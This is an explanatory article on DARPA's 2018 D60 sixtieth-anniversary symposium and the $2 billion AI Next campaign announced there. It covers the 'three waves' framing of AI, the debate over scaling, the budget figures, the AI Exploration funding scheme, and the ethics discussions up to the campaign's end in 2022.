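# The DARPA D60 Symposium of 2018 and the AI Next Campaign

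## What was the D60 symposium, and who spoke there?

The D60 symposium was a conference that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held for its 60th anniversary. It ran from 5 to 7 September 2018 at the Gaylord resort in National Harbor, Maryland, just outside Washington. Most of the talks on record were about subjects such as space launch, biological threats and brain implants. The event is linked to the history of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the closing remarks, in which DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced a research campaign called AI Next.

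### DARPA's origin and way of working

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Four months later, on 7 February 1958, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy established the Advanced Research Projects Agency, as DARPA was then named. When DARPA (2018) announced the symposium, it quoted his mandate that the agency provide for "the direction and performance of certain advanced research and development projects." President Eisenhower's first assignments to the agency were narrower, covering space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. Much of the space work soon passed to NASA, a new civilian agency.

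DARPA's leaders usually describe its purpose in terms of surprise. *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (Walker, 2018), given to a House subcommittee in March 2018, traced the mission to Eisenhower's commitment that the United States would be the initiator of strategic technological surprise. DARPA's website had a fuller version, in which the country would be "the initiator and not the victim" of such surprises. The aim is therefore both defensive and offensive. *DARPA'S 60TH ANNIVERSARY* (Reed, 2018), Senator Jack Reed's Senate tribute on the day of the anniversary, described an agency meant to anticipate new technological capabilities and also to pursue surprise on behalf of US forces.

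DARPA divides its research into programs, each with set goals and a limited life. A program manager at the agency runs each program, and outside teams from universities, companies and government laboratories carry out the research. To find these teams, DARPA publishes a Broad Agency Announcement, a public call for research proposals in a given area. It sometimes also holds a "proposers day" for people thinking of applying. At one such day in June 2016, DARPA (2016) offered sessions on quantum science and on cooperation between humans and machines, as well as beginners' sessions on how to engage with the agency. William Regli, who would also take part in D60, led the beginners' session on how universities work with DARPA.

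DARPA can only fund the ideas that outsiders bring to it, which helps explain why a defense agency would hold a large open conference.

### What DARPA announced beforehand

The event's full title was "D60: Breakthrough Technology | Past, Present, Future". Its website listed three purposes, which the calendar entry *D60–DARPA'S 60TH ANNIVERSARY* reproduced: to engage a broader range of scientists and technologists in universities and industry, to inform DARPA's partners about its priorities, and to use its past achievements to encourage researchers to work with it.

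DARPA changed its plan for the main sessions during the year. In February, according to the release reprinted in Space Daily's *DARPA Marks Its 60th Anniversary* (2018), it intended each of its six technical offices to host one plenary session and present a highlight of its work. The offices are the agency's main divisions and cover fields such as biology, defense sciences and tactical technology. By April, DARPA promised that the six plenaries would feature "world-renowned scientists, engineers, innovators, and ethicists" discussing where current advances were heading. Separate sessions would cover each office's current work and what it wanted to do next.

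DARPA planned 30 smaller breakout sessions, according to the University of Maryland's *Regli is speaker, 'Risers' workshop chair at DARPA 60th anniversary symposium*, published about two weeks before the event. The sessions would bring together program managers, former DARPA staff and industry partners. An exhibit hall would show selected programs from all six offices next to historical objects. DARPA also planned an anniversary dinner, with Admiral William McRaven, a former head of US Special Operations Command, as keynote speaker.

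Regli was to moderate a roundtable called "DARPA and Academia: Lessons and Insights", about how universities could bring their best ideas to national security problems. He had been acting director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office and by then directed a systems research institute at the University of Maryland. His panelists were Stephen Cross of the Georgia Institute of Technology, Alan Rudolph of Colorado State University and Stefanie Tompkins of the Colorado School of Mines. Tompkins had also led the Defense Sciences Office, and she became director of DARPA in 2021. Only the advance notices for the roundtable and McRaven's speech seem to survive, so it is not clear what anyone said at either.

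Regli also chaired a closed-door workshop for 50 early-career researchers, whom DARPA called "Risers". He had first organized the workshop for "Wait, What?", a DARPA technology forum in 2015. Program managers picked the participants, looking, as Georgia Tech's *Kintis Selected as a DARPA Riser* (2018) put it, for people able to find and use "innovative opportunities for technological surprise". Aviation & Defence Universe (2018) described how the selection would then proceed:

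- On 5 September, just before the symposium opened, each Riser would give a five-minute poster presentation to program managers, who acted as judges.
- Office directors and their deputies would choose the ten most exciting presentations for a second round.
- Three of those ten Risers would speak to the whole symposium on 7 September.

DARPA hoped that the Risers would think of the agency first when they had a big idea later in their careers, and that some would come back as program managers.

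The known participants worked in different fields. Panos Kintis of Georgia Tech studied data privacy. Connor Coley, a chemical engineering student, was looking for ways computers could help plan the synthesis of medicines (MIT News, *Connor Coley named 2018 DARPA Riser*, 2018). Negar Reiskarimian designed radio chips (Fernandez, *Electrical Engineering PhD Student Negar Reiskarimian Honored As 2018 DARPA Riser*, 2018). Sarah Rumbley of the defense company BAE Systems planned a poster on using probabilistic reasoning to make communication more efficient in networks with very little capacity.

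### What speakers said at the event

No complete speaker list or full agenda for D60 appears to be publicly available, but for the 2015 forum DARPA published the names of speakers and panelists with links to videos of their talks. The D60 speakers named below are only those mentioned by journalists, universities or descriptions of session videos, and are probably a small part of the total.

Walker gave the opening keynote on Wednesday 5 September. He argued that DARPA's mission had stayed the same for decades while the world around it had changed, and that technology alone would not solve the resulting problems. He then set out four "strategic imperatives" for the agency, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Sets Course for the Future* (2018) reported in some detail.

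1. Protect the United States from existential threats. Walker's examples included autonomous cybersecurity, sensors for weapons of mass destruction, defenses against biological threats, and ways to counter the hypersonic weapons of rival powers.
2. Deter large-scale wars against advanced adversaries, and win them if they come. Walker wanted to "disaggregate" military assets, which means spreading capabilities over many systems instead of concentrating them in a few. He thought that space and the electromagnetic spectrum might come to matter more than the traditional domains of war.
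3. Prepare for counterterrorism, fighting in large cities and "phase-zero" conflict, the military's term for the period before open hostilities. For this, Walker said, DARPA needed better models of the societies in which US forces were engaged.
4. Keep the lead in innovation by winning "the important tech races of this century".

Walker mentioned AI by name in the fourth of these. He put it first in his list of races, followed by advanced microelectronics, synthetic biology, neurotechnology, new methods of computing and a better understanding of social science. He wanted DARPA to be the first to understand such technologies, so that it could tell policymakers and the military how people might use or misuse them. He then spoke of applying them to national defense in a way consistent with "America's ethics and values". This is the closest the coverage of his keynote comes to a statement on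 the ethics of AI, and it applied equally to the other five fields.

The next day, Justin Sanchez, the director of DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, announced that signals from the brain could command three types of aircraft at the same time. The aircraft in the experiment were simulated, and the user was a paralyzed man named Nathan. In 2015, DARPA-funded researchers had enabled a paralyzed woman with a small surgical implant in her brain to steer a virtual F-35 fighter jet.

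When one of the simulated planes detected something, the system could also send a signal back into Nathan's brain, so that he could perceive part of the aircraft's surroundings. Sanchez said the experiment had taken place a "handful of months ago". Defense One's *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm* compared the advance to moving from a brain-controlled joystick to a real telepathic conversation. This comparison goes well beyond what Sanchez described, which was one user with an implant and three simulated aircraft. The article gives no figures for how accurately Nathan steered the planes or how much he could perceive through them.

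Sanchez also moderated a session on biological security and gave its keynote. According to a session description reposted by chadbecker (2025) in *DARPA BioNext 2018*, Sanchez presented a framework for countering bioterrorism and protecting troops. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig drew lessons from history, and Edward You of the FBI covered current threats from a law enforcement perspective. Nahid Bhadelia, a physician, talked about treating patients during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Neil Hermansen, a Navy SEAL, spoke about the challenges facing special operations forces.

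Another session dealt with weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Valerie Browning, director of the Defense Sciences Office, moderated it, and Vincent Tang, one of her program managers, gave the keynote. *Siegfried Hecker at DARPA's 60th Anniversary Symposium*, from CISAC, the Stanford security center where Hecker worked, names the other panelists as the journalist Peter Bergen and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Because an office director chaired each of these two sessions, they look rather like the office-hosted plenaries that DARPA had planned in February, although the descriptions do not call them plenaries.

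Space has the fullest coverage of any subject, in The Space Review's *DARPA and the future of space*. The speakers discussed failures openly. Todd Master, a program manager, reviewed almost 30 years of DARPA attempts to make launches cheaper. He said the Pegasus and Taurus rockets had worked but cost too much for wide use. A later program, Airborne Launch Assist Space Access, tried to put a 50-kilogram satellite into orbit with a rocket dropped from an F-15 fighter. It used an unusual, very energetic fuel, and the team blew up several engines before concluding that this was the wrong approach. DARPA was now trying a prize competition instead, offering $10 million to a company that could launch twice at short notice from two different sites.

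Other speakers on space were more upbeat. Paul "Rusty" Thomas presented Blackjack, a program to show that dozens or hundreds of small satellites could form a surveillance network able to withstand losses. Tony Tether, a former DARPA director, said the agency took on a major space program about once every ten years and was doing so again. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said DARPA had been "enormously helpful" to her company. SpaceX had benefited from a DARPA launch program while developing its first rocket, the Falcon 1, though the agency's role was limited and ended before the rocket reached orbit.

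Michael Griffin, who oversaw DARPA as under secretary of defense for research and engineering, sat on a panel about the future of space. He called nuclear power and propulsion a "no-brainer" for spaceflight and blamed politics for their absence. He also wanted to extract liquid oxygen on the Moon and beam energy between locations in space, but he did not say that DARPA should take on any of this.

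Griffin also praised the agency. Magnuson, in *For the Love of DARPA*, quotes him complaining that the country had gone from celebrating excellence to celebrating "averageness". Griffin considered DARPA an exception, and he approved of people there treating process "with a dismissive air". Because this praise came from the official in charge, at an anniversary event, it is better evidence of the culture that DARPA's leaders valued than of the agency's results.

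Three Risers addressed the general assembly on Friday 7 September. More than 1,900 people attended, according to *Dr. Emily Graczyk, Selected as a DARPA Riser*. Graczyk, a biomedical engineer, spoke about electrically stimulating the nervous system to study and augment touch and other perception. Her main research aimed to restore natural sensation to people who had lost a hand or an arm. Stefan Lee of Georgia Tech presented EmbodiedQA, a project in which a software agent has to move through a simulated building to answer a question about it. He spoke more broadly about the potential of training such agents in simulated environments, Georgia Tech (2018) reported.

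Lee's talk seems to be the only one on AI research for which a description survives. There is also no record of a session devoted to AI or ethics, even though DARPA had promised ethicists in the plenaries. But D60 had six plenaries and about 30 breakout sessions, and most of them have no public account, so there may well have been AI sessions that nobody wrote about. The reporter Steve Trimble came away with the impression that the agency's attention was moving from hardware to software. His article *DARPA Signals Strategic Shift To Software For Next Tech Revolution* described model aircraft standing "like memorial statues" on the exhibit floor.

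In his closing remarks on the Friday, Walker gave a better measure of how much of DARPA's work concerned AI. Before announcing AI Next, he said that about 80 of the agency's 250 programs were related to the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DARPA (2018) said the same day that it would issue several Broad Agency Announcements for new AI programs over the following 12 months.

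## What did Walker announce, and what was "third wave" AI?

In his closing remarks on 7 September 2018, Walker announced that DARPA would spend about $2 billion over five years on AI Next. The campaign aimed at "transforming computers from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving", he said in a statement DARPA released that day. Walker thought that existing machines could not be partners because they could not recognize a new situation and adapt to it. DARPA called the systems it hoped would do so "third wave" AI.

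### The closing remarks

Walker gave the campaign three strategic charges, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported:

1. Center DARPA's AI research on contextual reasoning, which means taking the surrounding situation into account when interpreting something.
2. Apply current and emerging AI to the hardest security problems of the day.
3. Study the inner workings of present AI systems, partly so that engineers could guarantee their performance in military and safety-critical uses.

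Only the charge on contextual reasoning was about third wave AI. The other two dealt largely with existing machine learning. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, led the campaign. When he and Walker met reporters in May 2019, he listed the charges in a different order, with the robustness of current systems first and the third wave last, according to the Defense Writers Group (2019) transcript.

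Walker also said that DARPA would build on companies' work and take on national security problems that companies avoided because the research was too risky or would not pay off soon enough.

The campaign's website divided the technical work into five areas. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* explains them as follows:

- New capabilities meant using AI to automate slow processes in the Defense Department. DARPA's example was accreditation, the lengthy approval that a software system needs before the military can use it. DARPA wanted to cut this to one day.
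- Robust AI meant learning how AI systems fail. DARPA already found AI useful for analyzing satellite images and managing supplies, but said that people understood its failures poorly. Troops in the field would need something more reliable.
- Adversarial AI was about deliberate attacks. An enemy can change an input in a way that would never fool a person, corrupt the training data, or break into the software.
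- High-performance AI meant getting more computation from less electricity. DARPA reported that it had run AI algorithms on analog hardware 1,000 times faster than on the best digital processors, and with 1,000 times the power efficiency. This area also included ways to train systems with far fewer labeled examples.
- Next-generation AI meant systems that could explain their actions and reason with common sense. The National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon's Next-Generation Technology*, an account of a DARPA briefing, gives the example of telling a household robot to "pick up the living room". People know what this means, but a computer of the time did not.

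DARPA's leaders expected the most from common sense. Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, told a Senate subcommittee that the "real breakthrough" in AI would not come without it. John Everett, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, used the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to show what a partner with common sense might do in *A Protean Technology*, an essay written for the agency's anniversary. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but the operators took the high pressure as a sign of too much water and overrode the emergency cooling. Everett imagined an AI system that could follow the conversation in the control room, check it against a model of the reactor, and suggest another cause. The system would also need a good idea of what each person already knew, because people would soon switch off a machine that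 interrupted them to state the obvious.

### Where the three waves came from

John Launchbury, who became director of the Information Innovation Office in 2015, devised the three-wave scheme. Galois, the company he founded, quotes him in *John Launchbury* (2023) as saying that he began talking about it that year to make sense of the rapid progress in machine learning and to put his office's research in context. In the blog post *Three Waves of AI* (2016), a researcher mentions hearing about it from him at a meeting. Arati Prabhakar, Walker's predecessor as director, also used it in her slides *Powerful But Limited*. AI Next therefore put more money into an idea DARPA had held for about three years.

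Launchbury compared the waves by four abilities: perceiving, learning, reasoning, and abstracting. He used "abstracting" to mean applying knowledge from one setting to another. A month after D60, Highnam (2018) presented slides that gave each wave a one-word label and a time period.

| Wave | Label and period | Source of the knowledge | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Describe, 1960s to 1980s | Rules written by experts | Reasoning about narrow, well-defined problems | No learning, poor handling of uncertainty |
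| Second | Recognize, 1990s to 2018 | Patterns in large data sets | Perceiving, classifying, predicting | Minimal reasoning, no grasp of context |
| Third | Explain, "emerging" | Explanatory models that the system builds | Intended to adapt to new situations and explain answers | Still a research goal |

Tax software is DARPA's usual example of the first wave. Tax experts write down the rules, and the program applies them to each case. Everett showed why this approach fails outside well-defined domains. A rule that birds can fly has exceptions for penguins, baby birds, dead birds and birds with their feet frozen in a pond, and nobody can list them all.

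Second wave systems get around this by learning from examples. Launchbury called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids" in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the fullest written version of his talk. A network consists of layers of calculations, which start out random. Engineers feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer, and adjust the calculations slightly to bring the two closer. They repeat this perhaps 100,000 times.

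DARPA had seen the benefits of machine learning in its own desert races for driverless cars. In 2004 no car got further than about eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not distinguish shadows from rocks. Five cars finished in 2005, after teams had turned to machine learning.

Launchbury nevertheless considered the results "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable." He showed a photograph that a system had captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat." C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017) describes the child as a baby with a toothbrush and quotes Prabhakar's comment that such systems are "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". Launchbury's other example was an adversarial attack, in which an engineer had added a carefully designed distortion to a picture of a panda. People could see no difference, but a vision system classified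 the altered picture as a gibbon with 99% certainty.

In Launchbury's third wave, systems would build models that explain what they perceive. He used handwriting as an example. An ordinary network might need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to recognize handwritten digits well. A system that has a model of how a hand moves to form each digit can look for the movements that would best explain a new character, so one or two examples may be enough.

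The boundaries between the waves were never very clear. Launchbury said that first wave methods had recently done well in a DARPA cybersecurity contest, and he wanted to bring the first two waves together. At the 2019 press meeting, Walker described the AI in a prosthetic arm with a sense of touch as first wave. Minutes later, Highnam cited the machine-learned connection between such arms and the brain as a second wave application.

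The idea of a partnership is much older than the scheme. Highnam credited it to J.C.R. Licklider "in DARPA back in 1960", but History of Information's *Licklider Describes "Man-Computer Symbiosis"* notes that Licklider was then at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman. He later joined the agency and funded some of its earliest AI research. In 2026 DARPA renamed Launchbury's former office the Information Processing Techniques Office, the name of Licklider's old office.

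Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) contains an early form of Walker's complaint. Licklider wrote that with the computers of his day "all the alternatives must be foreseen in advance", and that an unforeseen one halted the whole process until somebody extended the program. He wanted people to set the goals, judge the results and handle very unlikely situations, while computers did the routine work. AI Next aimed instead to have machines handle some of the unfamiliar situations that he had left to people. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, since he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

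### One tank, three kinds of system

Highnam's slides illustrated explainable AI with a sentence that a system might produce: "This is a Russian tank, it has a rounded front fender." The task of identifying a tank also shows how the three waves differ. The details and numbers below are invented, apart from the fender.

In a first wave system, experts write the rules. One rule might be that a vehicle with tracks, a turret and a large gun is a tank, and another that a tank with a rounded front fender is Russian. An operator can see exactly which rules produced an answer. But if mud hides the fender, the system cannot tell that the tank is Russian unless somebody has written a rule for that case. The system must also find the fender in a photograph, and it is hard to write rules that do this reliably.

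To build a second wave system, engineers train a neural network on 20,000 labeled photographs of vehicles. Given a new photograph, the network outputs "Russian tank, 96%". It may still be right when mud covers the fender, because it has learned many small visual clues, but the operator cannot tell which ones. If most of the Russian tanks in the training photographs stood in open fields, the network may have partly learned to recognize fields. If all the training photographs were taken in summer, its accuracy might fall to 60% in snow while the score on the screen stays at 96%.

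A third wave system would name the fender as its reason, so that the operator could check the picture. Highnam also wanted systems to monitor themselves, using a record of the conditions they were trained for and how well they worked in them. If a system's sensors detected different conditions, it would warn the operator that it would perform worse, or that "all bets are off". In the snow, its output might be "Probably a Russian tank, because of the rounded front fender. No training images with snow, so accuracy unknown."

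The reason a system gives is useful only if it is true. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, a 2024 interview with a DARPA official by the think tank CSIS, CSIS's Gregory Allen pointed out that language models can readily explain their answers, but the explanations often have nothing to do with the real cause. A network that had recognized the field could still produce an explanation that cites the fender.

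Self-monitoring does not require such an explanation. Highnam presented it as a way to make second wave systems more robust and did not list it under the third wave.

### Did DARPA need a new kind of AI?

Walker justified the campaign by arguing that machines lack contextual reasoning, so "their training must cover every eventuality", which is costly and "ultimately impossible". In his view, DARPA therefore had to look for a different kind of AI.

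The claim about training is too strong if taken literally. Everett wrote in the same year that a trained network can correctly recognize countless photographs it has never seen. Networks have trouble when inputs differ greatly from the training data or have been tampered with. A more careful claim would be that engineers cannot predict how well a system will work outside the conditions of its training.

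Walker's claim that no training can cover everything was better supported. Licklider had already observed that very unlikely situations, taken together, are often too probable to neglect. Testing has the same problem. Walker told reporters in 2019 that testing an autonomous system in the traditional way would take an almost infinite number of test points.

The solution may not have to be a new kind of AI. A system with broad enough training may handle most new situations because they resemble familiar ones in some way. Engineers can also accept that a learned system has limits and build safeguards around it. Highnam described a DARPA program of this type, Assured Autonomy, which added learned components and monitors to conventional control systems. He said the hybrids could adapt to more conditions than the original controllers, with guaranteed performance inside a defined range.

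DARPA also had no design for the third wave. "We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet," Highnam said eight months after the announcement. The third wave was a list of abilities that DARPA wanted, without a method for producing them. This makes it hard to classify large language models, which have many of those abilities but come from second wave methods.

### The objection from scale

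The main objection to DARPA's argument is that second wave learning, on a far larger scale, produced much of the adaptability that DARPA expected from a new approach. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* defends the general thesis behind this objection, computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Its examples include AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed programs full of expert knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with a generic design trained on a vast amount of text.

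Everett's essay allows a rough test because it lists things that no AI system could do in 2018. None could look at a picture of a cat on a suitcase and work out whether the cat would fit inside, or that a live cat might suffocate there but a plush one would not. General-purpose models now answer questions like these routinely. They can also learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which resembles what Launchbury hoped for from the third wave. He had expected such learning to require models designed around the problem, such as a model of how a hand moves when writing.

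In the March 2024 CSIS interview, Matt Turek, deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, described the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that larger models with more data will become more and more intelligent. Researchers have found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next piece of text improves with scale along regular trend lines. Supporters of the hypothesis go further and contend that a model can only keep improving at prediction if it builds an underlying model of the world.

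If they are right, second wave training can produce the explanatory models that Launchbury reserved for the third wave. Turek did not rule this out. He said he did not know how far current methods could go and had never in his career been less certain about the right technical approach. But he doubted that these methods guaranteed a model of the world good enough for broadly human-level intelligence, and he thought better algorithms would be "critical".

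For a while it looked as though scaling might be slowing down. In February 2025, a skeptical commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that more data and computation alone no longer brought the massive gains of earlier years. Its author had caught the new model Grok 3 describing an earthquake in Montana that never happened. The commentary conceded that developers had found they could also scale the time a model spends reasoning before it answers.

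Progress continued quickly. In slides for a talk at a dialogue systems conference, Marge (2026) listed the highlights, starting with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The list also includes Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. For February 2026, the slides list new models from Anthropic and OpenAI under "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. By late 2026, the strongest models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

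These results make a low ceiling much less plausible than it was in 2024. They fit more easily with what Turek said about algorithms, since reasoning models depended on new training methods as well as more computation. It is hard to say how much of the progress came from scale alone.

Some defenders of DARPA's scheme think the third wave has not yet arrived. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) puts language models in the second wave because they learn statistical associations from data. Its candidate for the third is "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, much as Launchbury had suggested. DARPA has funded this approach since 2023 through its ANSR program. The article argues that ANSR would be unnecessary if existing methods were sure to produce an intelligent partner, but the program's existence shows only that DARPA considered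 the question open. ANSR's budget, which peaked at $19 million in 2025, was tiny compared with what companies were spending on language models.

In *Don't just ask a chatbot* (2025), DARPA itself made the more specific criticism that tools based on language models only responded to users' questions and could not offer useful information unprompted. This criticism matters less now that AI agents can work through long tasks without further instructions. But Everett wanted AI in the control room that could interrupt a colleague at the right time, which is a different ability from finishing a task alone.

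The better reply to the objection concerns performance guarantees. Highnam said in 2019 that nobody could yet use a second wave system on its own in a safety-critical situation. Five years later, Turek thought that language models could help to summarize documents and automate bureaucratic work, but that this was far from making a life-or-death recommendation. He wanted "AI that we can bet our lives on". He has also said that benchmarks often fail to predict how AI systems perform in the real world, according to FedScoop's *DARPA's Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models*.

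A more capable model does not automatically solve this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old model misidentified one vehicle in 20 and a new one misidentifies one in 1,000. The new model is better, but a commander still does not know which vehicles it will get wrong, or whether the rate will hold in snow or against an enemy trying to deceive it. Scaling has produced much of the adaptability Walker wanted from the third wave, but not the guarantees he asked for in his third charge.

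## How was the $2 billion organised, and what followed the campaign?

The $2 billion was a total for dozens of research programs, some of which DARPA was already running when Walker made his announcement. Less than four years later, the agency's leaders decided that AI no longer needed a campaign because so many programs were already using it.

### What the figure covered

In its press release, DARPA promised "more than $2 billion in new and existing programs". Walker described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would include all of the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both totals included existing work, which matters more than the small difference between them. DARPA had funded AI for more than 50 years and would have kept doing so without a campaign.

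The number of programs also differs between accounts. In 2018 DARPA counted more than 20 programs that aimed to advance AI and more than 60 that applied it, which fits Walker's figure of about 80. DARPA's *AI Next*, a later summary of the campaign, gives the total as "some 50 new and existing programs". DARPA may have stopped counting some of the programs that only applied AI, but the summary includes no list to check this against.

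Over five years, $2 billion comes to $400 million a year. Highnam's October 2018 slides gave DARPA's budget request for fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019) as $3.4 billion, so AI Next would take up roughly 12% of the budget. About two-thirds of DARPA's money went to industry and 17% to universities. According to the Defense Writers Group transcript, Highnam told reporters in May 2019 that companies received most of the AI money too. He said that Google did not seem to need DARPA's funding, but that the two organizations compared notes on subjects such as detecting forged images and video.

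### How much of the money was new?

DARPA did not say how much of the $2 billion was new, but part of the answer is in its budget documents. According to *Information & Communications Technology*, a DARPA budget justification for fiscal year 2020, funding for the project "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis" rose from $69 million in 2018 to $97 million in 2019, and DARPA requested $161 million for 2020. Inside Defense reported a requested increase of $65 million for the agency's main AI portfolio, which is probably the same project.

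DARPA partly paid for this substantial growth by spending less on other computing research. In the same request, it cut a high-performance computing project from $52 million to $23 million.

Some of the growth also began before the campaign. In February 2018, seven months before D60, the previous year's edition, DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2018), attributed an increase for 2019 to new programs on AI and on collaboration between humans and machines.

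Figures for DARPA's AI research as a whole come from budget requests and from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates research on computing and networking. A White House fact sheet gives the request for 2021.

| Fiscal year | DARPA's AI research | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $409 million | Request | Inside Defense |
| 2021 | $459 million | Request | White House |
| 2021 | $412 million | Actual | NITRD |
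| 2022 | $457 million | Enacted by Congress | NITRD |
| 2023 | $412 million | Request | NITRD |

With the actual figure for 2021, the four years add up to about $1.69 billion, or a little over $420 million a year. Five years at that rate would cost $2.1 billion, so DARPA seems to have spent roughly what it announced, although only the 2021 figure records actual spending. The annual amount hardly grew between 2020 and 2023, so any large increase from the campaign must have come at the beginning.

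C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022) gives a higher estimate of about $2 billion invested through AI Next in four years, or an average of $500 million a year. The official totals may be too low because agencies report some AI work under other headings, such as robotics or cybersecurity. The totals also exclude classified programs, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

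### AI Exploration

Most of the campaign consisted of ordinary DARPA programs, which take a long time to set up. For quicker tests of new ideas, DARPA created AI Exploration (AIE), which it announced seven weeks before D60 in DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018). The rules are in DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018):

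1. DARPA posts a research topic, known as an AIE Opportunity, and accepts proposals for at least 30 days.
2. Each team proposes a project in two phases. The first is a feasibility study of roughly three to nine months, and the second is a proof of concept of roughly nine to 15 months. Together they should take no more than 18 months.
3. DARPA chooses the winners and makes the awards within 90 days.
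4. Each team receives fixed payments as it reaches agreed milestones, up to a total of $1 million for both phases. Any money that the team has to contribute itself counts toward this limit.
5. DARPA can commit to the first phase only, and then decide whether to fund the second on the basis of the results and the money available.
6. If a project succeeds, DARPA can pay the team to develop a prototype further. It can also start a larger program on the same subject.

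DARPA could move this quickly because it used "other transactions", a type of agreement exempt from the government's usual purchasing regulations. It also published a model agreement in advance to shorten negotiations. The Defense Sciences Office had already tried a similar process under the name "Disruptioneering".

The approach suited a campaign whose leaders did not know what third wave AI would look like. DARPA could try many ideas for up to $1 million per team before committing to a major program. Highnam also saw an advantage for graduate students, who could help write a proposal, get funding within three months, and do the research before finishing a one- or two-year degree.

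The topics varied widely. DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018) describes an early one, the automated discovery, curation and application of scientific knowledge. In July 2019 DARPA invited proposals on "Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning", according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues machine learning funding opp*. An ensemble is a group of models that produce a joint answer, and an attacker may find it harder to fool all of them if they differ. Highnam's examples included building the laws of physics into AI systems, and implanted electrodes that adjust as scar tissue forms around them.

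Highnam said that by May 2019 DARPA had started ten larger AI-related programs and made nearly $50 million in AIE awards. Each award was limited to $1 million, so there were roughly 50 or more in eight months. At that pace, AIE would have used almost a fifth of the $2 billion over five years. DARPA renewed the scheme in August 2019 and was still using it after the campaign.

### Ethics and the AI Colloquium

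DARPA brought its AI researchers together at an AI Colloquium in Alexandria, Virginia, on 6 and 7 March 2019. WashingtonExec's *DARPA Calls Together Defense Community for AI Conference* (2018) listed talks by program managers and researchers, poster sessions, an update on AIE and a panel on ethics. Danzig, who had spoken about biological threats at D60, moderated the panel. *Artificial Intelligence Colloquium* (2019), from the national security think tank CNAS, names the panelists as Patrick Lin, Heather Roff, and Paul Scharre of CNAS.

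Before the event, two DARPA officials discussed their concerns in AFCEA's *DARPA to Tackle Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Everett called autonomous weapons the "perennial concern" but expected other problems to become more important. He asked if soldiers facing an approaching tank would care whether a person or a computer was driving it. He also saw a dilemma in protecting US troops from an enemy that used autonomous weapons more aggressively and worried less about civilian casualties.

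Everett was more concerned about bias in systems made up of many machine learning components. Results might never be catastrophically wrong but could be slightly and consistently unfair to some groups of people. Developers would need ways to test for such bias, prove it existed and correct it. Browning, the other official, mentioned privacy and the risk of hackers getting into AI-controlled prosthetics and medical implants.

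Walker told reporters in May that the ethics session had lasted about two hours and was "one of the hits of the Colloquium". He said DARPA was only "starting to dip our toe in that water". When a reporter asked about weapons on autonomous systems, he said that a human should still make the lethal decision, but he left open whether that person had to be on board the vehicle. He gave this as his own view and did not mention a DARPA rule that would enforce it.

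Highnam said an ethical and legal panel was standard for all programs in DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, in addition to the normal protections for research participants. The agency was trying to work out an equivalent for AI, but it was "not in place yet". Highnam was also uneasy about treating AI as a special case, since people can misuse cars as well.

At least one program addressed ethics without waiting for an agency-wide solution. Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was developing drones to help prevent friendly fire and civilian casualties in city fighting. Glass (2019), in *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, reported that it formed an ethics advisory board at the outset. The program's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, said that DARPA might previously have considered ethics at the end of a program.

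### A clearance in a week, accreditation in a day

Two of the campaign's aims had measurable time limits: accrediting software in one day and completing automated security clearance vetting within a week.

DARPA did not firmly promise either. The press release listed them among areas that DARPA "may" explore, and Highnam's slides presented them as challenging problems to inspire researchers, alongside designing chips ten times faster and bridging breaks in the spinal cord. But DARPA wrote on the campaign's website that automating accreditation with known AI and other technologies "now appears possible", so it did not think this had to wait for third wave AI.

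Later descriptions of the campaign still mention clearances and accreditation, but omit the one-week and one-day targets. DARPA has since marked the campaign's pages as complete, and they give no result for either target. Faster clearances and accreditation would also have required other parts of the government to trust the automated checks and change their procedures, which a research agency could not bring about alone.

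### The end of the campaign

In April 2022, Tompkins, by then DARPA's director, said that AI Next had been successful and was close to ending. Almost half of the agency's 250 programs were developing AI or using it in new ways, she said, as C4ISRNET reported. "We don't feel that the major top-down push is necessary anymore," she said. Such a push was unusual for DARPA, which Walker himself called "a bottom-up place" where program managers find ideas and persuade the leadership to fund them.

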